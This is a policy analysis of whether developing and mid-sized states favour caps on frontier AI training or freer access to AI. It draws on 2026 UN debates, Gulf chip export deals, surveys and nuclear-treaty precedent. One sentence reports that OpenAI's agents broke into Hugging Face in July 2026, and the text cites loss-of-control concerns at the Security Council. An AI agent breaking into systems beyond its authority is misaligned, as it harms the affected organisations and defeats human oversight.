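The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by El Salvador and Estonia, neither of which has a frontier developer. The General Assembly had limited it to civilian AI and given it no power to make rules, and the co-chairs' summary of the discussion is not binding. The meeting therefore could not have imposed a cap, although any delegation could have asked for one.

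In its statement to the Dialogue, the Group of 77 (2026) called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". The South Centre used almost the same words at the same meeting, which suggests that the two should not count as independent evidence. The Group chose four areas for future work:

- permanent programmes to build skills and institutions
- voluntary funds to pay for them
- a Dialogue that arranges practical cooperation as well as debate
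- better coordination among UN bodies

It also proposed judging the Dialogue's success by whether more developing countries gained "access to knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partnerships". The Dialogue could fully meet that test without any limits on what frontier developers train.

The Group's July statement, its most prominent speech of the year, was softer on both access and safeguards than its speech at a preparatory session in May. It left out the earlier sentences about restrictions on technology flows and voluntary approaches, though the Group still wanted technology transfer, human oversight and safeguards against bias. The Group may have wanted a friendly tone for the first meeting of a forum it had worked to create.

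None of the three texts mentions frontier models, superintelligence or people losing control of AI. Where "training" appears, it means courses for people. The Group wants developing countries to do more than use finished products. In May it said that they must not remain "mere consumers", and in July it predicted that the next divide would be in the capacity to shape the technology, including the capacity to develop it. A very low cap on AI training could conflict with this aim, though a high one would not affect most members for years.

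The Group did set conditions that would apply to any proposed cap. It wants the United Nations to have the central role and governments to make the decisions, and in May it called any approach that excludes most of the world's population unacceptable. A limit that OpenAI and Anthropic agreed between themselves would not meet these conditions. Neither would MIRI's draft treaty, which Washington and Beijing would control at first. The Group's remarks about sovereignty and standards that a country lacks the capacity to meet also suggest that some members would resist frequent inspections. A government could raise all of these objections to who writes the rule and how it works, and still want the limit.

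### The Security Council in 2025 and 2026

South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired a Security Council debate on AI on 24 September 2025. Most of the concerns were about how AI is used and about inequality. According to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*, members worried about military misuse and the digital divide, and disagreed about whether to govern AI centrally or leave it to each country. According to the UN's official summary, France's delegate said that AI must serve peace and the common good, while David Lammy, then Britain's deputy prime minister, saw only one way forward, "resilience".

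A year later, France held the Council's presidency and called a briefing for 23 September 2026 (SC/16462). *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued that the matter belonged before the Council because AI puts dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry within more people's reach. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that July, and the heads of both companies were among the speakers, as was Anthropic's Dario Amodei. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) notes that Australia's prime minister disclosed the Medicare breach on the day of the briefing.

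The clearest requests for a limit on building came from invited guests. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, called for licensing of frontier AI and dismissed the companies' argument that competition leaves them no choice: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." Sam Altman told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Amodei first proposed a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, a limit on use that is easier to agree on. He also proposed ways for states to assess frontier models and verify what they can do.

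BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that Altman added that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". He was inviting the governments in the room to take part in those decisions, and France came closest to accepting. Its foreign minister, who chaired the meeting, said that AI capabilities must develop no faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. Taken literally, this would require developers to wait whenever testing fell behind, much as Amodei's pacing would. France did not set a threshold or say who would decide when testing had fallen behind. Its statement was still much more specific than its general remarks of 2025, most likely because of the summer's incidents. Speeches from 2025 may therefore be a poor guide to what other governments think now.

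Britain's foreign secretary wanted governments to ensure that AI is safe and that companies are transparent. Russia, which has AI companies but none near the frontier, agreed that humans must control AI but wanted each state to choose its own controls. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause, and that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". That warning would have been clear to governments that depend on American chips, and it may explain some of the silence about limits on building AI. China's ambassador asked for equal attention to development and security.

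Ten of the UN Security Council's 15 members are elected for two-year terms. In 2026 they were the Democratic Republic of Congo, Liberia and Somalia from Africa; Denmark, Greece and Latvia from Europe; Colombia and Panama from Latin America; and Bahrain and Pakistan from Asia, according to allAfrica's *Liberia Flexes Diplomatic Muscle At UN* (2026). None of them has a frontier developer. A resolution passes with nine votes if no permanent member vetoes it, so these ten could supply the votes for a limit on building AI, but either the United States or China could block it.

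Pakistan, the most populous of the ten, sent its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports that Dar called for human control over AI, warned of misinformation and cyberattacks, and objected to technological exclusion. He also welcomed the Global Dialogue and backed a Chinese-led initiative for cooperation on AI. The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality* (2026) reports his remark that AI must not become "another facet of ongoing arms race". He seems to have been talking about weapons, though a full stop to the AI arms race would presumably slow frontier training. Dar's position combines a limit on the use of AI with freer access to it.

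The press gave the smaller members little coverage. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report for China's state news agency, quotes five governments, all permanent members. The Democratic Republic of Congo and Liberia had a chance to influence the Council because they held seats, but their presence is not evidence for or against a limit on building AI.

Pakistan spoke on the subject again in November, telling the UN Security Council that decisions about nuclear weapons must stay strictly under human control, according to Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026). Pakistan has nuclear weapons, so the rule would restrict its own armed forces as well as India's. A cap on frontier training would restrict Pakistan far less, since no Pakistani company is close to reaching it, but news reports of its speeches do not mention such a cap.

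### The General Debate

National leaders speak at the UN General Assembly's General Debate every September. In 2026, speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation. In its account of the debate, the UN highlighted questions of control, accountability and equitable access.

Two thirds of the speakers thus spent some of their limited time on AI. The count measures attention to AI, but not which limits the speakers wanted. A president who promised to train 10,000 programmers would count the same as one who demanded a halt to superintelligence. Someone would have to code all 128 statements by what the speakers asked for before the debate could be strong evidence for any of the three views.

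Many developing countries wanted a greater role in shaping the rules, as Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) reports. This request does not fit neatly under building, access or use. A government can ask for a vote before deciding how to use it. It may want to stop others from imposing a rule on it, or to secure a rule that it cannot impose by itself. The demand has some urgency because important talks are happening elsewhere. The Center on International Cooperation describes coalitions of like-minded states and a narrow agreement between the United States and China on AI incidents, alongside the UN's slower universal process.

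### Thirteen statements compared

The table classifies 13 statements and requests from 2026. "Looser" and "tighter" describe how the speaker wanted limits on access to change. For the Group of 77, "none" means the full text contains no such request. For the others, "none reported" means only that news reports do not mention one.

| Speaker and occasion | Limit on building | Limits on access | Limit on use |
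|---|---|---|---|
| Group of 77 and China, 8 May | None | Looser: non-discriminatory access to computing and models | Safeguards against bias, surveillance and manipulation |
| Group of 77 and China, 13 May | None, but wants companies to be accountable | Looser: technology on concessional terms | Human oversight |
| Group of 77 and China, July | None | Looser: technology, finance and infrastructure | Human oversight; safeguards against bias |
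| Pakistan, Security Council, September | None reported | Looser: no technological exclusion | Human control over AI |
| Pakistan, Security Council, November | None reported | None reported | Human control of nuclear decisions |
| France, Security Council, September | Yes, in principle: capability must not outrun control | None reported | None reported |
| United Kingdom, Security Council, September | Partly: safe AI and transparent companies | None reported | None reported |
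| Russia, Security Council, September | No common limit: each state decides | None reported | Human control, on national terms |
| Australia, on the Medicare breach, September | Partly: objected to OpenAI's late disclosure | None reported | None reported |
| Finland and Norway, AI safety summit, November | Probably: control of frontier models, without details | None reported | None reported |
| India, talks on Claude Mythos | None reported | Looser, for its own agencies | None reported |
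| Euro-area finance ministers, on Claude Mythos | None reported | Looser: access for the euro area | None reported |
| Switzerland's financial regulator, on models like Mythos | None reported | Tighter: broad availability is a risk | None reported |

These rows are not a representative sample, so the number in each category does not estimate how many governments hold a view. The first three rows come from one bloc with one set of negotiators, the last three rows concern a single model, and Europe is heavily overrepresented relative to its share of the world's governments. The table omits UN officials because they do not speak for governments and cannot commit member states to anything. Those omitted include Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, who has called for red lines on AI, and Secretary-General António Guterres, who in September counted "runaway AI" among three existential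 threats.

No single row contains both a limit on building and looser access, but the rows for some countries contain both when read together. France asked for capability to keep pace with control, and Finland asked for control of frontier models. Their finance ministers also belong to the euro-area group that demanded access to Mythos. In both countries, one part of the government worried about what the developers were building while another wanted to use it. The European Union also regulates the largest developers through its AI Act and asked Anthropic for access to Mythos.

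The European evidence is limited. The AI Act does not cap training, and France, where Mistral is based, is not a clear example of a state without a frontier developer. Europeans wanted Mythos for banks and cybersecurity agencies, which is much narrower than wanting Anthropic to sell it to everyone. Norway and Finland are clearer examples, but neither explained publicly in detail what control of frontier models would involve.

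### The comparison with autonomous weapons

Some governments without frontier developers have asked directly for binding rules on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's decision. Pakistan called for a ban in 2013. In 2023, more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean governments met in Costa Rica and asked for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has also called for a binding ban on autonomous weapons that operate without human control, and he repeated the call at the Security Council in 2025.

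In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed resolution 79/62, which called for more talks on lethal autonomous weapons, by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee backed a further resolution by 156 to 5, and this time the United States was among the opponents. Neither resolution banned the weapons, and voting for talks is easier than accepting a treaty. India, which has a large army but no frontier developer, voted against a similar resolution in 2023.

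The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons work by consensus, so a few reluctant states can delay the rest. In November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments agreed to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to write a text, but the conference did not decide whether the text would be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

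These would still be limits on use even if a treaty also banned making the weapons, because they would not restrict the training of general models. More than 150 governments were willing to vote for a resolution that the United States opposed, so fear of the United States cannot fully explain why so few of them ask for a cap on frontier models. Many probably care less about such a cap, or have not thought much about it.

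The comparison is not quite fair to frontier AI, which is a newer subject. In 2013 hardly any government had joined Pakistan's call for a ban on autonomous weapons, and campaigners had spent over a decade explaining the issue to foreign ministries before the 2025 vote. The Security Council held its first meeting on the safety of frontier models only in September 2026. The United States can also retaliate more directly over frontier AI, since it licenses the chips and has shown that it can cut off the models. A small country that votes against it on frontier AI could put its hospitals' software at risk, which a vote on weapons would not do.

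### Which of the three views the evidence supports

The public evidence suggests that most developing countries put access to AI first. The Group of 77 asked for it in all three speeches and in July made it the test of success. China's part in the drafting weakens this evidence, but Pakistan also asked for access when it spoke for itself, and India spent months trying to get access to Mythos. The same governments also wanted human oversight, protection from surveillance and, for weapons, binding law.

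In parts of Europe, governments asked for both stricter limits on building AI and freer access to it, but the two requests came from different ministries and nobody presented them as a single policy. In 2026, Pakistan and most of the Group of 77 asked for freer access with limits on use. Some governments may also want limits on building and leave them out of their speeches, for the reasons already given, but the claim that developing countries want such limits is based on an account of their interests rather than on their statements.

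None of the speakers in the table argued that free access would defeat a limit on building. Switzerland's regulator feared broad availability because attackers could misuse the models against banks. The absence of this argument suggests that many governments have not yet had to face the problem, but it doesn't refute the view that the two limits cannot be separated. Whether 50 owners of large clusters would respect a cap depends on chips and inspectors, and governments could be wrong about it.

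The Group of 77 has not said publicly whether "access to foundational models" means use over the internet or a copy of the weights. It also has not said whether its members would admit inspectors to large data centres in return for chips. Most importantly, no government has had to show how much either limit matters to it. A draft resolution offering technology to every country that accepted a cap on training would make Pakistan, Liberia and the others choose publicly whether to accept that trade, but nobody has put one to a vote.

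## How these governments differ from one another

A resolution that offered technology to states that accepted a cap on training would probably split the states that have no frontier developer. Kenya has few advanced chips to inspect and would gain from cheaper ones. The United Arab Emirates already buys tens of thousands of these chips, and a cap would restrict how its data centres could use them.

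The table sorts these states into four groups. The last two columns are inferences from each group's circumstances and recent choices, because very few of these governments have stated a position on both limits.

| Group | Owns | Wants to buy | Fears | Limit on building (inferred) | Limits on access (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-rich buyers: UAE, Saudi Arabia | Capital, energy, large data centres | The best chips, in bulk | A change of mind in Washington | Against a low cap | Loose for themselves, with little reason to want the same for others |
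| Large states building their own models: India, Brazil | Engineers, big markets, some chips | More chips; the strongest models for defence | Lasting dependence on foreign companies | Against a low cap; open to a high one that they help to write | Looser |
| Wealthy US allies: Australia, Japan, much of Europe | Regulators, research institutes, valuable markets | Early access to the strongest models | Accidents at the developers; losing access overnight | Stricter in several countries, less clearly in Japan | Looser for trusted states, strict for China |
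| Poorer states with little computing: Kenya, Malawi | Few chips, often unreliable power | Cheap hosted models, open weights, shared computing | Being left out | Little interest either way | Looser |

### Chip deals with the Gulf states

In May 2025 the UAE announced a campus of AI data centres in Abu Dhabi that would draw 5 gigawatts of power, more than any similar site outside the United States. The project centres on Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that the Abu Dhabi-backed company G42 is developing with American partners (Hancock, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, 2026).

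That November, the US government allowed G42 and Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. A GB300 performs about 2.5 times as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100, so each company's allowance was equivalent to roughly 87,500 H100s. The AI Diffusion Rule would have capped the UAE and Saudi Arabia at the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s each over three years. At the efficiency assumed earlier, 35,000 GB300s could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 33 days. Humain has said it plans to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, about 17 times its allowance.

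Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged the department to publicise the requirements. Other governments would then know what they had to do to get similar chips.

In July 2026 the UAE got much better terms. Its government agencies and a list of approved companies can receive AI chips without a licence, while every other company in the country still needs one. The beneficiaries include G42, its affiliate Core42, Amazon and xAI (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The rule gives the two approved Emirati AI companies until 6 April 2027 to "become U.S. companies" (Federal Register, 2026, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab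 Emirates*). If they don't, they must apply again to keep their status. The UAE also reaffirmed a promise to match its AI investments at home with investments in American data centres (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE*).

The UAE therefore obtained easier access by letting Washington choose which Emirati companies to trust, and perhaps by letting two of them become American companies. Few governments could offer as much. The US notice also cites the UAE's role in the American campaign against Iran and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States.

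Much of the Gulf's new computing power is for American customers. In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced up to 84 megawatts of capacity, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed US customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI plans a 500-megawatt data centre with Humain. A strict cap on training would reduce demand for such sites, although companies would still need them to run finished models. Inspectors enforcing a cap would also have to visit the Gulf before almost any other region without a frontier developer. Both governments would probably oppose a strict cap.

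The Gulf governments also have little reason to want free access for everyone. If Egypt could buy the same chips on the same terms, American companies would have somewhat less reason to build in Abu Dhabi. But they worry more urgently that Washington could tighten its terms again. Members of Congress renewed their push for chip-control bills after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, left in November 2026. Hancock reports that the Gulf governments' immediate concern is slower approval of further exports.

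### The UAE as a member of the Group of 77

In June 2026, shortly before the UAE received these terms, its mission to the UN spoke at a UN briefing on the scientific panel's first report. The mission aligned itself with Uruguay's statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, then added its own questions about the rights of people with disabilities, the use of AI in humanitarian work, and the effects of data centres on energy and water supplies. It did not mention chips, export controls or limits on training.

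Later that month Emirati officials went to Washington for a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led group of states that cooperate on the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. They brought representatives of G42 and Core42, and the UAE signed a joint statement in favour of "pro-innovation" regulation, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*.

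The Group of 77 had asked in May for access on non-discriminatory terms. American licensing of AI chips discriminates among the Group's members, although most are unaffected. According to the Federal Register notice, Washington enforces the licence requirement only for certain groups of countries, which include Vietnam and much of the Middle East but not Kenya. The UAE's exemption therefore gives it an advantage over some other members. The UAE may sincerely support cheaper computing for Ghana, and it gave up nothing by aligning itself with the bloc. But Uruguay's speech gave no indication that one of the countries behind it was about to get a private exemption. India, Singapore, Qatar and the Philippines also belong to both groups. The Group of 77's more than 130 governments therefore cannot be assumed to want the same thing.

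Signing the Pax Silica statement is not strong evidence either. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarizes the 35 signatories' commitment as "pro-growth policies over strict regulations". But critics call the initiative non-binding and unfocused, as Bean notes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Finland and Norway were members by June and still called for control of frontier models in November.

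Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of the summit, said that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). But that same week, the US directive against foreign users was still keeping Anthropic's two strongest models from every foreign government at the summit, including Pax Silica members.

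### India and Brazil at the India AI Impact Summit

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first in the series of global AI summits to be held in a developing country. Prime Minister Narendra Modi told other leaders that India's national AI programme had 38,000 GPUs (AI chips) and would add 24,000 within six months, according to Digital Watch's *Leaders’ Plenary* (2026). The programme rents them cheaply to Indian start-ups. Even if all 62,000 were as fast as an H100, they would provide less computing power than the chips G42 alone may buy, and India has more than a hundred times as many people as the UAE.

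Modi came closer than most leaders to giving the reasons for a limit on building AI. He described the "paper clip problem", a thought experiment in which a machine told only to make paper clips uses up the world's resources to make them. He concluded that AI needs clear human values and guidance. He also asked for a "glass box" instead of a black box, meaning safety rules that outsiders can see and verify. Verifying OpenAI's rules would require some view into the company, so this goes further than a ban on biased software, but it would not stop the company from training any model.

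India probably accepts that very capable AI could be dangerous, but it has practical reasons to dislike a low cap. If its public programme used its pool of 62,000 H100s to train a single large model, the training run would pass MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about 11 hours. A ceiling at the level of the 2026 frontier would leave Indian companies free to grow for years.

Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, was more worried about who controls AI. He said the result is domination rather than innovation when a few people control the algorithms and the infrastructure. He wanted rules for big technology companies to protect human rights, privacy and creative industries, with the United Nations in the lead. These proposals are mostly limits on use. Lula also said Brazil's congress was discussing a law on AI and a policy to attract data centres. Chatham House's *Can the UN close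 the global AI gap?* (2026) reports that Brazil's national AI plan supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners.

India joined Pax Silica, while Brazil took part in China's initiative for an international AI organisation focused on developing countries. Brazil might therefore find it easier than India to vote for a limit that the United States opposed, but not for one that China opposed.

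Devex's *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit* (2026) reports that 88 countries and international organisations at the summit signed a text on sharing AI resources fairly, but could not agree on how to regulate AI. The American delegate, Michael Kratsios, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

### Wealthy allies of the United States

Australia and Japan signed the original Pax Silica declaration in December 2025, according to *The Pax Silica Declaration* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry. The European Union joined in June 2026. Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026) says Helberg presented the group as an alternative to the UN's Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement that the EU had also supported. These governments want to be part of the American supply chain, and several also want to restrain the companies it ultimately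 supplies.

The EU has kept duties for the largest developers in its AI Act, while Japan's 2025 AI law mainly promotes the technology and contains no fines. Australia became more interested in regulation after the Medicare breach. At the New Delhi summit, Canada announced its support for LawZero, a non-profit led by Yoshua Bengio that works on AI systems able to police other AI systems. Supporting a safety laboratory is politically easier than backing Bengio's later call at the Security Council for licensing of frontier AI, because it imposes no requirements on OpenAI and does not annoy the US government.

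Canada's AI minister also told the summit that countries need more choices than "a hegemon and a hyperscaler" (a giant cloud company). That remark reflects the allies' main worry about access. These countries can normally buy what they want, so they would gain little from a general loosening of export rules and more from a guarantee that Washington will not cut them off again, as it did in June 2026. Most of them also share some of Washington's concerns about China, so they probably want secure access for trusted countries rather than freer access for all.

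### Poorer states with little computing

Most poorer states are so far from being able to train a frontier model that the prospect has little effect on their policy. According to *An Open Door*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, the world's data centres used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, nearly as much energy as all households in sub-Saharan Africa are expected to use in 2030.

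At the New Delhi summit, Kenya's technology minister, William Kabogo, said that "true access" includes affordable computing, trusted cloud services, representative data and skilled people, according to Digital Watch. He added that AI systems that do not work in Kiswahili will not serve citizens fairly. Kenya would still lack most of this if the United States abolished every export control, because a lack of money limits its access more than the law does.

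Several African governments hope to share the cost. Lacina Koné, head of Smart Africa, which promotes digital projects across the continent, told Devex that no African country can pay for large-scale computing alone. An "AI factory" initiative in Africa is developing models in local languages and charging for its services in local currencies, which protects customers if their currency loses value.

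Until such projects grow, these countries mostly face what Chatham House describes as a choice between closed American systems and open-weight Chinese models. Their dependence on open weights makes it harder to argue for combining a cap with free access, because a durable cap would probably rule out publishing models close to the frontier. A rich country could pay for hosted access instead, but a poor one would lose the best free model available to it. The loss would be small for a ministry that adopts models two years late, and larger for a start-up in Nairobi that builds on each new release.

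These governments probably have no firm view on a cap. They could support one that came with money and computing power, but they would have reason to vote against one that took away the newest free models and gave them nothing in return.

### Whether ambiguity pays

A government may also deliberately avoid taking a position. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that "technological swing states", which have real technical ability but no firm allegiance to either the United States or China, gain influence from uncertainty about AI.

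The argument starts from the fact that even developers cannot fully explain what a large model does, so buyers and governments rely on audits, certificates and reporting rules. Washington and Beijing cannot easily verify each other's claims, so a third country with trusted institutions can test, certify and mediate. If that country joins one side, it loses some of its value as a go-between and could be stuck with the wrong technology or partner if circumstances change.

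Tran gives three examples. South Korea delays, for example by obtaining temporary American waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep equipping their factories in China, where more than half of South Korea's chip exports went in 2024. Singapore cooperates with different powers on different tasks and offers testing and governance frameworks that others can adopt. India tries to change the terms of the debate, and used its 2023 G20 presidency to move discussion from caution and security towards development.

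The same reasoning could explain some of the silence about limits on building. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government joins a coalition for a cap early. It gains 10 if the coalition succeeds and loses 6 through American retaliation if it fails. If the government instead waits until success is certain, it gains only 8, because others have written the rules, but it risks nothing. With a 30% chance of success, joining early is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 6 = −1.2, and waiting is worth 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. Joining early is better only if the chance of success exceeds 75%. If every government reasons this way, the coalition never forms, even if all of them want the cap.

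Ambiguity has worked less well for securing access. South Korea's waivers depended on American officials, who signalled in 2025 that they might revoke them. The UAE got its chips by moving closer to Washington, which the US notice gives as the reason. Tran does not claim that swing states act from a deliberate plan, and the three cases cannot show that ambiguity, rather than Korea's factories or India's size, gave these countries influence. The argument is most convincing for votes and declarations, where a country can easily keep its options open.

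### What surveys show about public opinion

The public in many of these countries expects to gain from AI and also wants rules for it. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Of those surveyed, 83% expected AI to bring a range of benefits and 70% thought regulation was necessary, so at least 53% held both views (83 + 70 − 100). About three in five people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with two in five in advanced economies.

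For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. It interviewed more than 28,000 people outside the United States. Across the 25 countries, a median of 34% were more concerned, 16% were more excited and 42% felt both equally. About half of Australians and Brazilians were more concerned, compared with 16% of South Koreans.

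Pew also asked whom people trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. Foreigners thus have less trust in the two governments that could directly restrain nearly all frontier developers than in the European Union. In India, 89% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively.

None of these questions mentions slowing the training of stronger models. Someone who wants "regulation" may be thinking of deepfakes or job losses, and concern about AI in daily life could lead to limits on using AI just as easily as to limits on building it. Both surveys predate the incidents of summer 2026.

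Even a clear majority for a cap might not decide how a government votes at the United Nations. Citizens do not choose the governments of the UAE or Saudi Arabia in national elections. In democracies, few people vote on AI policy, and diplomats have to consider chip supplies and military alliances, which surveys do not cover. Brazilians are among the more worried people in Pew's survey, yet their politicians discuss how to attract data centres. Survey answers may also change quickly in poorer countries, where fewer people have heard much about AI.

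### Where the divided preference is most and least plausible

Australia, Finland and Norway are the most likely to favor both stricter limits on building AI and freer access to it. They have no frontier developer to protect, they rely on American models, and their governments have publicly complained about a developer's conduct or asked for control of frontier models. Even they would probably not want freer access for China.

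A preference for tight limits on building AI and loose limits on access to it is least plausible for the UAE, followed by Saudi Arabia. Both earn money from the growth of computing, and the UAE also holds a privilege that would be less valuable if everyone had free access. The UAE might well prefer loose limits on building and tight limits on other countries' access.

India and Brazil clearly want freer access, but their support for a cap on frontier training would depend on how high it was and who wrote it. Poorer states would also benefit from freer access and have less at stake in the level of the cap. They hold a large share of General Assembly votes, so a UN majority for limits would need support from many governments that have so far shown little interest in the subject.

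## What nuclear treaties show about the same division

In July 2017, 122 governments without nuclear weapons voted at the United Nations for a treaty to outlaw them. Most were developing countries, whose diplomats have so far said very little about a cap on frontier AI. Since the 1960s, states without nuclear weapons have argued with nuclear-armed states about how many weapons those states may build and who else may have nuclear technology. This is the longest record of governments bargaining over both kinds of limits on a technology they lack.

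### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970 and now has 191 members, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

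The table sorts the main articles, using the text in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Here a limit on building restricts making weapons, and a limit on access restricts supplying weapons, nuclear material or the equipment to produce that material.

| Article | Rule | Whom it binds | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Do not hand over nuclear weapons or help others to make them | The five nuclear-weapon states | Access |
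| II | Do not make nuclear weapons or acquire them | Everyone else | Building, and access from the buyer's side |
| III | Accept international inspection of all civilian nuclear material; export none without inspection | Inspection: states without weapons. Exports: all members | A condition on access |
| IV | Respect every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy, and share equipment and knowledge | All members | Freer access |
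| VI | Negotiate in good faith to end the arms race and disarm | All members, but mainly the five | A promise to negotiate a limit on building |

The five nuclear-weapon states accepted no ceiling on their arsenals, no deadline for disarmament and no inspectors to count their warheads, while the other members accepted a complete ban and inspections. States without the bomb got a written right to civilian nuclear technology, but only a promise of talks about the weapons that others were building. A similar AI treaty would forbid Malaysia from training frontier models but entitle it to use AI in its hospitals. OpenAI and DeepSeek could keep training models without limits while the United States and China discussed a cap.

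Non-nuclear states still had a good reason to sign, because Article II also binds their neighbours. Many governments feared a bomb in a neighbouring country more than another thousand in the United States.

### Where reactors and bombs overlap

The bargain assumes that a country can have nuclear power without getting close to a weapon. Uranium enrichment makes this difficult because the same centrifuges can produce both power station fuel, which typically contains about 4% of the isotope uranium-235, and bomb material, which contains about 90%.

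Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. On standard assumptions, turning natural uranium into one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90% takes about 193 units. A country could instead start from about 27 kilograms of reactor fuel enriched to 4%, which took about 143 units to make. It would have done 74% of the work before doing anything that looked military.

Governments disagree about whether Article IV covers enrichment. Britain told the 2026 conference that the treaty confers no "standalone right" to it, according to a United Nations transcript. *The Priorities for 2026 NPT Review Conference (4)* (2026), from Iran's Foreign Ministry, claims a right to the full fuel cycle, which includes enrichment. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), President George W. Bush asked the main supplier countries in 2004 to stop selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to states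 that did not already have it, but they could not agree. The Obama administration then tried to get individual customers to promise to forgo the technology. The United Arab Emirates did so in 2009, in return for American nuclear cooperation, and it now has reactors but no enrichment plant.

A cluster large enough to train a frontier model is AI's closest equivalent of an enrichment plant. Hosted access is more like buying reactor fuel from abroad, since the customer gets the benefit and the supplier keeps the sensitive technology. The Emirati nuclear deal of 2009 also resembles the country's chip deal of 2026. In both, the Emirates got better access by accepting American conditions that many other governments would have resented.

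### What the Non-Aligned Movement asks for

The Non-Aligned Movement is a group of about 120 mostly developing countries. Its NPT members speak as a bloc that includes none of the five nuclear-weapon states. Its statements are therefore better evidence of what states without the technology want than statements by the Group of 77, which speaks on AI jointly with China.

Uganda spoke for the Non-Aligned Movement at the start of the 2026 conference. In the *Statement by the Republic of Uganda* (2026), it called nuclear disarmament the movement's "highest priority" and asked for a convention to eliminate nuclear weapons in phases, by set dates. It described the modernisation of arsenals as part of a new arms race that violated Article VI. It also said every state has the right to a full national fuel cycle.

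A week later Indonesia spoke for the same bloc about civilian technology. The Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026) objects to "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries, including those from "non inclusive and targeted export control regimes". The bloc asked the conference to reject any restriction on exchanging what is needed for peaceful nuclear energy.

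So at one conference, a large group of states without the bomb asked for both stricter limits on building and freer access. No government in the earlier table of AI statements asked for both in a single speech. But the Movement also demanded a complete ban on nuclear transfers to states outside the treaty with uninspected facilities, a group that includes Israel. In another Indonesian statement that day, it argued that suppliers should impose no restrictions on treaty members that have accepted comprehensive inspections, and that the five nuclear-weapon states should accept full inspections too.

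Under that position, a state that accepts inspections gains the right to buy. This resembles the arrangement that would allow large AI clusters in any country that admits inspectors. The Movement has been much less accommodating in the separate dispute over how intrusive inspections may be.

### Resistance to the Additional Protocol

Ordinary inspections under the NPT mainly check the material and sites that a government declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden much of a weapons programme. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the inspections, approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that adopts it gives the agency more information and lets it visit undeclared locations.

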